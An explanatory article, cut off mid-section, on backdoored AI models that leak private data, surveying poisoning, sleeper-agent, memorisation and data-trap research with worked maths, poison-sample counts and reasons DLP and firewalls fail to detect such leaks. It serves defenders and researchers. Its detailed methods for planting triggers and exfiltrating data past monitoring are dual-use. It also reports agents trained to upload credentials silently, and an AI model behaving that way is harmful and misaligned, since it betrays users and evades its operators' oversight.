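# Backdoored AI models that leak user data when triggered, and why data-loss prevention and firewalls miss them

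## What a backdoored model is, and what firewalls and data-loss prevention inspect

A backdoored AI model behaves normally until a chosen input or condition triggers it to do something its owner never intended, such as giving a wrong answer, running a harmful command, or leaking private data.

Suppose an insurer downloads a free language model from a public repository. Its engineers train the model further on several thousand customer letters so that it answers in the firm's style, then put it behind a public chat page. Staff test it for weeks and notice nothing odd. Months later, a stranger types a particular phrase into the page, and the model replies with a customer's name, address and policy number. The stranger needed only black-box access, meaning the ability to send a model inputs and read its outputs, which the chat page gives to everyone. They didn't have to steal a password or break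 into a server.

The insurer got no alert from its firewall, which allows or blocks network connections, or from its data-loss prevention (DLP), which inspects files, messages and traffic for sensitive content.

### The parts of a model

In a post on its research into detecting backdoors, Microsoft divides a language model into weights and code. The weights are the learned numbers that determine what the model computes. The code consists of program files that ship with the model, define its architecture and run when someone loads, trains or uses it. A third part, the computation graph, matters for some attacks. It is the fixed list of operations through which a model turns inputs into outputs.

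One layer of a simple neural network shows how the three differ. It computes

a′ = φ(w·a + b)

where a is the list of numbers arriving from the previous layer, w and b are weights, and φ is a fixed function such as "replace negative numbers with zero". The graph is the recipe: multiply, add, apply φ, pass the result on. The code builds that recipe and runs it. Somebody who changes only the values in w and b leaves every program file as it was. This is why Microsoft treats the two kinds of tampering differently. Malicious code in a model's files is ordinary malware, and malware scanners are the first line of defence against it. Poisoned weights contain no malicious program for a scanner to find.

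Companies rarely train a model from scratch. They usually continue training an existing one on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning stored information from the insurer's letters in the model as many small adjustments to its weights.

A model can also handle private data that isn't stored in its weights. Its context is all the text it can read while producing one reply: the user's message, the earlier conversation, any documents the software has fetched, and usually a system prompt, which contains instructions from the application's designer. Some models can also act by making tool calls, which are structured requests for surrounding software to perform an action, such as a web search. An agent is a model connected to software that carries out these requests. Many agents also have persistent memory, which is stored outside the model and keeps information from one session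 to the next.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that stays dormant until a chosen trigger activates it. The trigger can be a word, a topic, a date or even the length of the input. The US standards agency NIST (2025) has a narrower official term, the backdoor poisoning attack, in which tampering during training makes a model behave as the adversary chooses whenever an input follows a particular pattern. The wider sense is more useful for data leaks because some of them start in the model code or the computation graph. NIST's survey also describes "architectural" backdoors, which alter the model's structure.

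*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a harmless example. A small model correctly answers questions about capital cities, even when the user suggests the wrong city. But when a certain short phrase, the trigger, comes before the question, the model agrees with the user's mistake. The attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the backdoor does what its maker intended, and it is close to 100% for a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary questions the model gets right. It is about 88% for Khilar's models, and a well-made backdoor leaves it unchanged.

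Normal acceptance testing measures accuracy only on inputs without the trigger. Finding the trigger phrase by trial and error is also unrealistic. The model Khilar used most has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words and word fragments), so there are about 119 trillion possible three-token phrases. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, which makes guessing somewhat easier.

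NIST adds that a trigger must be rare in the normal operating environment, or users would stumble on it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) planted backdoors that made agents run an attacker's command, and compared two triggers. The largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of test prompts when the trigger was a string of characters that almost never occurs in ordinary text, and on 92.7% when it was a file path containing a particular company's name. The second trigger complicates NIST's condition, because such paths are rare elsewhere but routine inside that company, whose own staff would set off the backdoor during normal work.

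### Who can plant a backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor at several stages between the collection of raw data and the running service. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested several of these on agents in *Malice in Agentland*. A data supplier can sell or publish training examples that already contain the backdoor. An honest supplier can also pass on poisoned examples if an attacker has tampered with the websites or tools they came from. In the paper's tests, poisoning as little as 2% of the recorded agent sessions used for training made the agent leak confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present.

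A model's publisher has more freedom than a data supplier, since the publisher controls the data, the training procedure and the files that users download. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built the kind of release a malicious publisher might make. Their agents handled software tasks competently, but once the system date reached a chosen year, they also uploaded the user's credentials on at least 99.6% of requests. At the standard output setting, the agents' replies never mentioned the upload. The insurer's model came from a malicious publisher.

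People who convert models to other file formats can also add backdoors, but they get less attention. Models often need conversion before they will run on a phone or a faster server, and volunteers post converted copies for others to use. Whoever converts a model can rewrite its computation graph without changing any weights, and few users compare the copy with the original.

Insiders can also plant backdoors. Banerjee, who writes on AI integrity for the policy institute IAPS, points out that most of the data used in the later stages of training is private, so an attacker needs inside access to poison it. With that access, they can also study the developer's data filters and write poison that passes them. An insider with access to the deployment servers can skip that work and swap the approved weights for a poisoned set, which no check on the training data would catch.

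### BadNets and Sleeper Agents

NIST credits the first backdoor poisoning attack to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They trained a classifier of US traffic signs to misread a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign carried a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. Across three sticker designs, the attack worked on 90% to 94% of stop signs, while average accuracy on clean images was 87% to 90%, compared with 90% for a model without the backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor partly survived when the researchers retrained the model on Swedish signs, with accuracy of 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the sticker. *BadNets* considers two kinds of customer, one who pays an outside firm to train a model and one who, like the insurer, downloads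 a model from a repository.

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, working with the AI developer Anthropic, applied the idea to modern language models in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to produce harmful output when the prompt contained a cue, such as a statement of the current year, and to behave well otherwise. They then applied the kinds of safety training that developers use to remove bad behaviour. Microsoft and Banerjee both report that the backdoors survived this training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to adjust the model.

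Later results are mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, disabled a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues planted theirs earlier, in the web text from which a model first learns language, and the same kind of training made almost no difference. The attack success rate on their largest model was 92.0% before preference training, 91.3% after it, and 92.7% after a final round of reinforcement learning. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which factor decides the outcome. A company that plans to fine-tune a downloaded model should probably assume that a backdoor would survive.

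### How much poisoned data a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker doesn't need more poisoned documents to backdoor a larger model, even though it trains on more text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were designed to make the model produce gibberish when it saw a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250.

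The 13-billion-weight model trained on about 260 billion tokens. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so together they came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data, roughly twenty times the share, but the attack was about equally effective on both models. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined success when Souly and colleagues raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

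The experiment demonstrated only gibberish, with no access to memory and no theft of data, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, so it does not show that 250 documents can plant a data leak. Souly and colleagues also left open whether their backdoors would survive the later stages of training, and found that further training on clean text weakened a related backdoor.

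The number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but the number an attacker needs depends heavily on what the backdoor has to do, and more complicated behaviour seems to need more. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 161 fine-tuning experiments with their credential-stealing agent. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those examples made up nearly half the data, and success became common at around 1,000. Hu and colleagues, working with web text, planted a command-running backdoor with 2,500 documents, but it fired on only 1.4% of test prompts. With 200 times as much poisoned data, it fired on 20%.

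Clean training examples can also help a backdoor work as intended. In the runs by Pallakonda and colleagues, agents that saw more poisoned examples than clean ones often stole credentials without waiting for the trigger, which would make them easy to catch. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a certain first name appeared, but it never did. After they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the name appeared and never when it did not. Their explanation is that the model doesn't learn to connect the name with the behaviour when every example contains the name, and the clean examples supply the contrast. The backdoor still required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

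Defenders therefore cannot rely on a large clean dataset to dilute a backdoor to nothing. They also cannot clear a suspicious batch of data by testing it alone, because a batch that does no harm in that test may still do harm in the full mixture.

### Collection, waiting and release

The stop-sign classifier and the gibberish models had a trigger and a hidden behaviour, but they held no user data. A backdoored model needs access to such data to leak it, and each of these attacks is easier to follow in three stages.

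In the collection stage, private data enters the model's weights, context or persistent memory, where the model can later draw on it to reproduce it. The victim usually supplies the data, as the insurer did by fine-tuning the model on its customers' letters, and is usually entitled to handle it.

In the waiting stage, which may last for a single conversation or for years, the model works normally. The backdoor exists only as weights, program files, an altered graph or entries in a memory store, so a defender who wants to find it before it does any harm has to look there.

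In the release stage, the trigger arrives and the model outputs the data. It may do so as text in a reply, as it did on the insurer's chat page, or inside a tool call that sends the data to another machine. Both routes produce egress, which is traffic that leaves an organisation's network. The difference matters for defence because a reply travels back over a connection that the visitor opened, while a tool call may open a new connection to an address the company has never dealt with.

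### How a firewall reaches a decision

A network firewall checks where traffic comes from, where it is going, which protocol it uses, and which port it is addressed to. A port is a number that identifies a service on the receiving machine. The firewall compares these details with an ordered list of rules and applies the first one that matches. The last rule usually blocks whatever the earlier ones don't allow. Most firewalls also track open connections, so a server's reply can pass without its own rule.

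The insurer's list might allow anyone to reach the chat server on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, and block every other connection from outside. It might let the training machine reach only one software repository. The stranger's connection matches the first rule, so the firewall admits it before the stranger sends any text.

A web application firewall sits in front of a web server, usually where it can read the traffic unencrypted, and examines the content of each request: the web address, headers and form fields. It compares these with signatures of known attacks, such as a fragment of a database command in a box meant for a surname. Many products score each match and block the request when the total passes a threshold. They can also limit how many requests one visitor sends, and some check responses for signs of trouble such as database error messages. The signatures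 describe attacks on web software, so they don't distinguish a trigger made of ordinary words from any other question sent to a chatbot.

### How data-loss prevention reaches a decision

*Data Loss Prevention (DLP)*, from Washington University in St. Louis, defines DLP as the measures an organisation takes to detect and stop the "unauthorized use and transmission of sensitive data", a definition the university attributes to NIST. DLP products look for that data in use, in motion and at rest, the three states named in IBM's *What is data loss prevention (DLP)?* For the insurer, these would be a letter open on an employee's screen, the same letter attached to an outgoing email, and the folder where the letters are stored. In each case the software has to determine whether the content is sensitive, which it does in three main ways.

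Pattern rules are the most familiar. They flag card numbers, US Social Security numbers or a firm's own internal terms, according to CyberDefenders' *What is Data Loss Prevention (DLP)?* Order numbers and tracking codes look much like card numbers, so the rule for payment cards usually adds a checksum called the Luhn check.

Suppose an employee pastes 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that payment companies publish for testing, into an email to an outside address. Data-loss prevention software finds sixteen consecutive digits starting with 4, as Visa numbers do. Working from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds everything up. The eight undoubled ones contribute 8, the seven doubled ones contribute 14, and the doubled 4 contributes 8, for a total of 30. A valid card number must give a multiple of ten, so the software blocks the email or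 reports it. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the email would go through. One in ten random sixteen-digit numbers passes this check, so many rules also require a word such as "expiry" nearby.

Exact-match fingerprints detect sensitive data that has no recognisable pattern. The insurer gives the DLP system a list of its real policy numbers and surnames, and the system stores a hash of each one, a short code computed from the original that is hard to reverse. It then hashes the words in outgoing messages and looks for the same codes. A rule might require a surname and a policy number from the same customer record, which keeps false alarms low. For whole documents, the software hashes overlapping runs of words and counts how many an outgoing text shares with a protected one. The method is precise because it matches exact text, but a policy number with one character changed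 no longer matches its stored hash.

A DLP system can enforce document labels without inspecting the text. An author or an automatic classifier attaches a tag such as "Confidential" to a file, and the system applies the rule for that tag, for example that no such file may leave by email. Because the labels are attached to files, they did not carry over to the model when the insurer fine-tuned it on several thousand labelled letters. The training software used only the text to adjust the weights.

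## Training code that makes a model memorise its data (2017)

When the insurer fine-tuned its model, traces of the customers' letters ended up in the weights as a side effect. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) showed that whoever writes the training code can deliberately make a model store chosen data, then recover that data from the finished model. The researchers knew of no earlier work on training algorithms designed to leak data.

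In this scenario, the victim is a data owner, such as a hospital, that has private records but few machine-learning specialists. It runs someone else's training code on a machine with no outside connection. Whoever wrote the code sees neither the data nor the training run, and the owner afterwards erases everything on the machine except the model. Services roughly like this existed in 2017. Algorithmia, a marketplace where developers sold programs to run on customers' data, advised customers worried about leaks to use only programs without internet access.

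Song and colleagues assumed that this isolation worked perfectly. The data still gets out through the model, which the owner later publishes or offers as a service. The owner first tests the model on records held back from training and rejects it if its accuracy is poor, so the malicious code must store the data without noticeably reducing accuracy.

### Hiding data in the weights

If the owner publishes the weights, the attacker can read the data directly from them. Each weight in these models was a 32-bit number, far more precise than a model needs. Changing the last bits of a weight barely affects the model's answers, because it is like changing the last few digits of 0.48213907. In the simplest version of the attack, the code trains an ordinary model and then overwrites those last bits with compressed training data.

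Song and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorts posts from online discussion groups into 20 topics. It had 2.6 million weights, and they could overwrite 22 bits of each before accuracy dropped significantly. That gave them about 57 million bits, or 7 megabytes, enough to store 70% of a training set of more than 10,000 documents. The classifier was right 80.6% of the time both with and without the hidden data.

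Other versions store the data during training, by nudging the weights towards values that match it. A customer who read the code could mistake this for regularisation, a standard technique that keeps weights from growing too large. These versions hold less data, but one stored 25 photographs in a face classifier almost perfectly, without making the classifier less accurate.

The owner can easily destroy data hidden in the last bits of the weights by replacing those bits with random noise, which leaves the model working as before. Many companies would do something similar by accident, since they shrink models before deployment by rounding the weights (quantization) or deleting the least important ones (pruning). Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, found that even small changes of this kind made the hidden data unrecoverable.

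Their own attack, GradLock, survives such processing. It writes training images into selected weights before training and keeps those weights fixed, so training adjusts the rest of the model to compensate. The image data is stored in the main value of each selected weight, so rounding does it little harm. After the researchers deleted 30% of the weights and trained the model further, the recovered faces were noisy and had lost some colour, but were still recognisable.

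Kim and colleagues also gave 30 final-year software students a face-recognition task that included the tampered code. Five tried to inspect the code, and one found the malicious part, using an AI code-review tool. The students had little experience of deep learning, so specialists might do better. The paper also describes secure research environments where analysts may export a trained model but not the data. Auditors there typically check what leaves for data files, but don't examine what the model's weights encode.

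### Spelling data out through labels

Many owners keep the weights private and give customers only black-box access. For this setting, Song and colleagues designed an attack they call capacity abuse. They assumed that the attacker sees only the label the model chooses, with no confidence score, which makes the attack harder.

The malicious code adds examples to the training data without changing the training algorithm. These examples are meaningless images whose labels encode real training data. In a classifier that labels faces as male or female, one label can stand for 0 and the other for 1. The model memorises these arbitrary pairs while learning its real task. Because the code generates the images by a fixed procedure, the attacker can recreate them later, submit them in order and read the stolen data from the model's answers. Each image is in effect a trigger that releases one bit. The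 code resembles data augmentation, which is commonly used to enlarge a training set with altered copies of its examples.

The training photographs for the gender classifier were 50 pixels wide and 50 high. Song and colleagues stored them in 16 shades of grey, and it takes four bits to distinguish 16 shades, because 2⁴ = 16. At one bit per query, a single face therefore needs

50 × 50 pixels × 4 bits = 10,000 queries.

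They recovered 17 faces this way, which took 170,000 queries. The faces were a little coarse but recognisable.

A model with more labels leaks more data in each answer. Song and colleagues also attacked a model that recognises 530 people. Each of its answers carried four bits, so extracting a face took 2,500 queries. Extracting the first 100 words of a document from the 20-topic text classifier took about 425 queries.

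Google Cloud allows most users of its image-recognition service 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, extracting one face would take under six minutes, and extracting all 17 would take about an hour and a half. At one request every ten seconds, a face would take about 28 hours. The operator's server log would show one customer sending 10,000 small images per face and getting a single word back for each. This would stand out on a site where people upload a few holiday photographs, but much less on a service for businesses that process whole photo libraries.

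Anyone who opened the submitted images would see that they weren't faces. But a web server normally logs the time, address and size of each request, not the image.

### Why accuracy tests show nothing

As with other backdoors, the owner's accuracy test contains no triggers, so it can reveal the attack only if memorising the meaningless images makes the model worse at classifying real faces. Accuracy fell from 97.4% to 96.9%, and an owner with no clean model for comparison would have no reason to question the lower figure.

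The model could do both tasks because it had spare capacity. Song and colleagues showed this by training networks of several sizes on the same photographs plus 11,000 added images. The small networks classified gender about as well as the large ones but made many more mistakes when reproducing the hidden labels. The extra weights in the large networks did little to improve gender classification and were available to store data.

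A model has less room to memorise extra data without losing accuracy when its main task is harder. The model that recognises 530 people lost 2.6 percentage points of accuracy with 55,000 added images and 3.7 points with 110,000. An owner who knew what accuracy to expect might have noticed the drop.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that GPT-style language models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. Song's gender classifier stored 170,000 bits in 460,000 weights, or 0.37 bits per weight, roughly a tenth of that figure. The comparison is loose because the classifier was a different kind of network, but it is consistent with the small loss of accuracy. By the same estimate, a language model with a billion weights could hold up to 450 megabytes, although its ordinary training data would take up much of that.

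Fine-tuning can also make a model memorise data. Companies often fine-tune by training a small set of added weights, called a LoRA adapter, and leaving the original model unchanged. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured a storage capacity of 2 to 3.4 bits per added weight on a small test model. On a larger model, an adapter with 550,000 weights held about 170 kilobytes, enough for many names and policy numbers. They also hid two-digit secrets in the training records for an ordinary task. Standard fine-tuning, with no malicious code, stored 92% of the information in those secrets.

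### Memory Backdoor

Capacity abuse is slow because each answer reveals little. In *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024) found a much faster way to extract data through the ordinary interface. Their tampered training code gives every stolen item its own trigger. When the attacker submits the trigger for a particular part of an image, the model outputs that part.

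The method is fast because it reads all of the model's output. A classifier normally computes a score for every possible class, but Luzon and colleagues trained theirs to return pixels instead when it receives a trigger. A model with 100 classes can return 100 numbers at once, enough for a 10-by-10-pixel patch in one colour. A small colour photograph takes nine patches in each of three colours, or 27 queries. The method needs a service that reveals the scores, or at least the probabilities calculated from them, whereas Song's attack works even when the service returns only the winning label.

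The attack made classifiers less accurate. With 5,000 stored images, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 62.2% on a standard set of everyday objects and by almost 9 points on a face-recognition task. An owner who had also trained a clean model would probably have noticed the drop, but without that comparison might have concluded that the task was difficult.

A medical model was more vulnerable. Luzon and colleagues made a model that outlines regions in brain scans store its entire training set of about 3,000 images, and its outlining score fell by 4.2%. They suspect that such models are easy targets because they are already designed to produce images.

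The attacker can also be fairly sure that any clear image they extract is real training data, because the models returned noise when Luzon and colleagues submitted triggers for items that did not exist. The attacker can therefore submit triggers in order and stop when the noise begins. Earlier methods for extracting memorised text from language models gave no such assurance, since a model can generate a plausible but false customer record as easily as it can repeat a real one.

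Luzon and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model with 783 million weights, and a single query could return a complete training example. The model stored 10,000 programming exercises, and another AI model judged 96% of the retrieved answers equivalent to the original code. Results were weaker for 5,000 general question-and-answer examples, of which 27% came back nearly perfect and 37% at least roughly right. The researchers scored these by text similarity, so the gap between the two results may partly reflect the scoring. The programming model's success rate on its real task fell from 31% to 28%.

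Data owners often remove duplicate records before training, because models are more likely to memorise text they see repeatedly. This does not stop the attack, because the tampered code repeats the chosen records during training.

Luzon and colleagues found a way to detect their triggers in image models by measuring how disordered each input and output was. Checking inputs easily caught triggers that filled the whole image, but it scored only 55 to 59 on triggers hidden inside a normal photograph, where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect. Checking outputs raised the score to at least 97, because a patch of an image looks nothing like a normal set of class scores. For language models, they recommended removing random-looking strings from prompts but did not test this.

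That advice would not stop a later attack by Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*. They tampered with the software that executes the training process, one level below the training code. Their triggers were ordinary-looking reading-comprehension questions, and the model answered with common English words that stood for the stolen values, so neither the questions nor the answers contained a random string. They avoided opening network connections because egress monitoring could have caught them. The attack recovered its data without error in all 19 combinations of model and dataset they tried, but the data was only a few dozen bits describing how the owner had trained the model, and included no user records.

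Other researchers have reduced what the attacker needs to control. Song and colleagues needed to supply part of the victim's training code, and Luzon and colleagues tested only tampered code, although they argue that poisoned data would also work. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) criticises Memory Backdoor for storing whole samples blindly. It moves the attack into the model's own code, which picks out secrets during training. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that needs no malicious code on the victim's machine. The publisher of a model plants a backdoor in its weights before release, and can later extract the data that others used to fine-tune it.

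## Pretrained weights that capture the data used to fine-tune them

A company can avoid tampered training code by writing its own and downloading only a model's weights. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that tampering with the weights alone can be enough for an attack. They altered a pretrained model once, before release, so that a victim's ordinary fine-tuning wrote individual training examples into its weights. The alteration took a few seconds on a laptop.

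In the main scenario, the victim downloads the model, adds a new final layer for a classification task, and fine-tunes all the weights on private data. The attacker cannot access the victim's computer or observe the training run. Later the attacker obtains the fine-tuned weights, perhaps because the victim publishes them or ships them inside a phone app, and extracts the private examples from them.

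### How one unit stores a training example

The attack uses a property of a single unit, which computes one number in a layer's output with the layer formula given earlier:

h = ReLU(w·x + b)

Here x is the input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The unit therefore fires (outputs a nonzero value) only when w·x + b is positive, so a strongly negative b makes it fire rarely.

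Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the model's error L would rise if that weight rose slightly. Let g stand for the effect of the unit's output on the error, ∂L/∂h. While the unit fires, a small increase in b raises h by the same amount, so the gradient for b is g. The same increase in the first weight of w raises h by that amount times the first number in x, and likewise for the other weights. Therefore

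gradient for b = g

gradient for w = g·x

and dividing the second by the first gives x, the training example itself. When the unit doesn't fire, both gradients are zero and its weights stay as they were.

Suppose a photograph has only two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.2), and the attacker released a unit with weights w = (1, 1) and bias b = −0.7. Then w·x + b = 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0.1, so the unit fires. Suppose also that g is 20 and that training subtracts one tenth of each gradient from the corresponding weight.

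| | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | (1, 1) | (12, 4) | (−0.2, 0.6) |
| b | −0.7 | 20 | −2.7 |

The attacker knows the values before training and reads them afterward. The two weights in w fell by 1.2 and 0.4, and b fell by 2. Dividing 1.2 and 0.4 by 2 gives (0.6, 0.2), the original photograph. The attacker doesn't need to know g or the size of the training step, because both cancel out in the division.

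### A trap that closes after one use

Earlier attacks on federated learning used this division. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model on their own machines and send only the weight changes to a central server. A malicious server can do the division as soon as a change arrives, whereas Feng and Tramèr assumed an attacker who sees only the finished model, after thousands of further training steps.

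Those further steps can ruin the stored example. If the unit fires again for a second photograph, its weights change again, and the division returns a mixture of the two. With equal values of g, the photographs (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) would come out as (0.4, 0.5). After a few dozen photographs, the result would be a grey blur.

Feng and Tramèr therefore designed units, called data traps, that fire once and then switch off permanently. The unit in the table already behaves this way. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so after the update the largest possible value of w·x + b is 0.6 − 2.7 = −2.1. No later photograph can make the unit fire, so its gradients stay at zero and the stored example remains unchanged through the end of training.

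The trap closes only if g is positive and large. To make g large, the attacker connects the unit to the model's output through a very large weight. When the trap fires, its signal overwhelms the rest of the model and pushes the answer towards an arbitrary class. That answer is usually wrong, and correcting such a large error sharply lowers the unit's weights, which closes the trap.

With C classes, the arbitrary answer has a 1/C chance of being right. When it is, the correction goes in the opposite direction, so the trap opens wider and later examples overwrite the first. About one trap in ten should fail on a task with ten classes, and one in a thousand on a task with a thousand.

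The attacker also has to decide how easily each trap fires, without seeing the private data. A trap that fires too rarely may catch nothing, while one that fires too easily may catch several examples in the same training step and mix them. The workable range is wide because a dataset is usually far larger than the group of examples processed in one step. In the first experiment, the dataset had 10,000 images and each step processed 64, so a trap needed to respond to more than one image in 10,000 but far fewer than one in 64. Feng and Tramèr set theirs to respond to about ten in 10,000. They tuned this on the fine-tuning data for convenience, and argue that a real attacker could estimate it from a similar public dataset.

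### Images and sentences recovered from fine-tuned models

The first experiment used a small image classifier with 256 units in each layer, 64 of which served as traps. Feng and Tramèr trained it for 20 passes through CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With a failure rate of one in ten, at most about 58 of the 64 traps could be expected to hold a clean picture. Most of the recovered images were indistinguishable from the originals. The rest were either mixtures of two pictures or unreadable.

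An attacker can also make the traps more likely to catch a certain type of record. When the researchers set a trap's starting weights to match a particular picture, the trap tended to catch pictures that resembled it, often with a very similar background.

The researchers then built traps into two widely used pretrained models, ViT for images and BERT for text. Both are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input into pieces, such as words or square patches of an image, so a simple trap would catch single words from many different sentences. They therefore arranged the traps in groups that activate together on all the pieces of one input.

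The attack recovered recognisable greyscale images from a ViT fine-tuned to sort pictures into 101 categories. It also recovered nearly complete questions from a BERT fine-tuned to sort questions by topic, including one about how the date of Easter is determined. A few of the questions had stray words at the end. Across all the tasks, the attack recovered dozens of examples from datasets that held thousands. Leaking a few dozen patient records would still be a serious breach for a hospital.

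The backdoored image model, a ViT, reached 82.6% accuracy on the 101 categories, compared with 95.0% for an untouched one. Removing parts of the model to make room for the traps lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, and the traps themselves lowered it by another 8.7. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could hide the loss by starting from a larger model, but they did not test this. Traps that fail to close can also ruin the whole model during fine-tuning. Feng and Tramèr report results from runs where this did not happen, reasoning that a victim whose training failed would try again with other settings.

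### Attacks through queries alone

An attacker with only black-box access can sometimes work out the weights of a simple model from its outputs. Feng and Tramèr sent artificial inputs to their small image classifier and looked for the point at which a trap switched on. This point is easy to see in the model's output because each trap has a large weight behind it. Finding it for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture revealed the trap's weights, and therefore the picture stored in them. The whole attack took fewer than 10,000 queries, about as many as Song and colleagues needed for one face.

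This works only if the service accepts arbitrary numbers as input and returns precise scores, and a chat page does neither. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* dismisses the method as impractical against language models for this reason.

Black-box access is more useful for a membership test, which determines whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker must have the record and choose it before releasing the model. The attacker sets up one unit to fire only for that record, so the weights attached to the unit change only if the record appears during fine-tuning. The attacker submits the record to the model before release and again after the victim deploys it, then compares the outputs. Feng and Tramèr describe this test as perfect, with no false positives or false negatives. If the dataset contains only patients with a certain illness, a positive result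 reveals that person's diagnosis.

### Differential privacy with an untrusted starting model

Organisations with sensitive records can train with differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence the finished model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

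Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here δ is a tiny allowance, such as one in 100,000, and ε is the privacy budget. Ignoring δ, a budget of 1 means no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it. A budget of 8 raises the limit to nearly 3,000 times.

The standard method, DP-SGD, caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every training step. Less noise gives a more accurate model but a larger ε. Feng and Tramèr cite a production system with an ε above 8, even though an ε of 8 gives a guarantee of about 3,000 to 1, which sounds almost worthless.

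Such budgets seemed acceptable because the proof behind them assumes a very bad case, in which the attacker sees the noisy update at every step and some weight has a large gradient when the record is present and none when it is absent. An attacker normally sees only the finished model, and an ordinary model is unlikely to contain such a weight. Tests on ordinary models supported this optimistic view. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) reports that attacks were much weaker when the attacker could not see the intermediate updates.

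Feng and Tramèr backdoored image classifiers so that one chosen record put nearly all of its gradient on a few known weights every time it came up in training. The attacker needed only the model's outputs before and after fine-tuning. By their calculation, the attack leaked between 64% and 73% of what the privacy proof allows, for privacy budgets from 1 to 8.

At a privacy budget of 8, the leak corresponds to an ε of about 5.8, so some results would be more than 300 times as likely if the record was in the data than if it wasn't. At a budget of 1, the leak corresponds to an ε of 0.64, and no result the attacker looks for would be twice as likely. The differential privacy guarantee still holds, since its proof covers any starting weights. But if a company accepts a loose budget because real leaks are usually much smaller than the budget allows, it has to trust whoever supplied the model.

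The evidence comes from small classifiers with most of their layers frozen, which got only 36% to 52% of test images right. The leakage figures were calculated from how the backdoor behaves, not measured over repeated attacks. But *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), a separate study, supports the general point. Its tests started from deliberately bad weights, looked only at the final model, and revealed much more leakage than earlier tests of that kind.

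### Data traps and adapters

Feng and Tramèr tested extraction only on classifiers whose owners fine-tune every weight, and left LoRA to later research. This matters because a trap can store data only in weights that change during training, and LoRA changes only the weights it adds.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Leakage*, partly overcame this obstacle in federated learning. Their attacker is the central server, which gives participants the model and an adapter to train. The server hides traps in an adapter next to the model's input layer. In the standard test, ten participants had 800 examples each, and the adapter had 2,000 traps. A cryptographic protocol hid the participants' individual updates, so the server had access only to their sum, but it could still recover one participant's data.

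The attack recovered between 53% and 80% of the victim's examples on four language models, including GPT-2 and a version of Llama, depending on the model, dataset and training method. It worked about as well when the victim fine-tuned the main body of the model with LoRA. The earlier image model lost accuracy, which might have exposed the attack, but GPT-2's accuracy on a news-sorting task hardly changed.

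The recovered text was nearly exact when participants trained with plain gradient steps. Most language-model training uses a method such as AdamW, which rescales each step and carries over information from earlier ones, so the simple division no longer works exactly. Shi and colleagues limited the resulting errors by letting each trap change only once. One recovered passage about Beyoncé called her "Beyoncy" and had many small words replaced, but the places she visited were intact.

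The trap layer cannot use LoRA, because LoRA compresses the weight changes and loses too much of the stored example. The attack also depends on a server that provides the adapter and receives the updates, so it doesn't apply if a company like the insurer creates its own LoRA adapter and trains on its own machines.

### A language model that repeats its fine-tuning queries

*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes an attack that does work against such a company with only black-box access. It is also much simpler, because the publisher plants the backdoor by ordinary training instead of designing units by hand.

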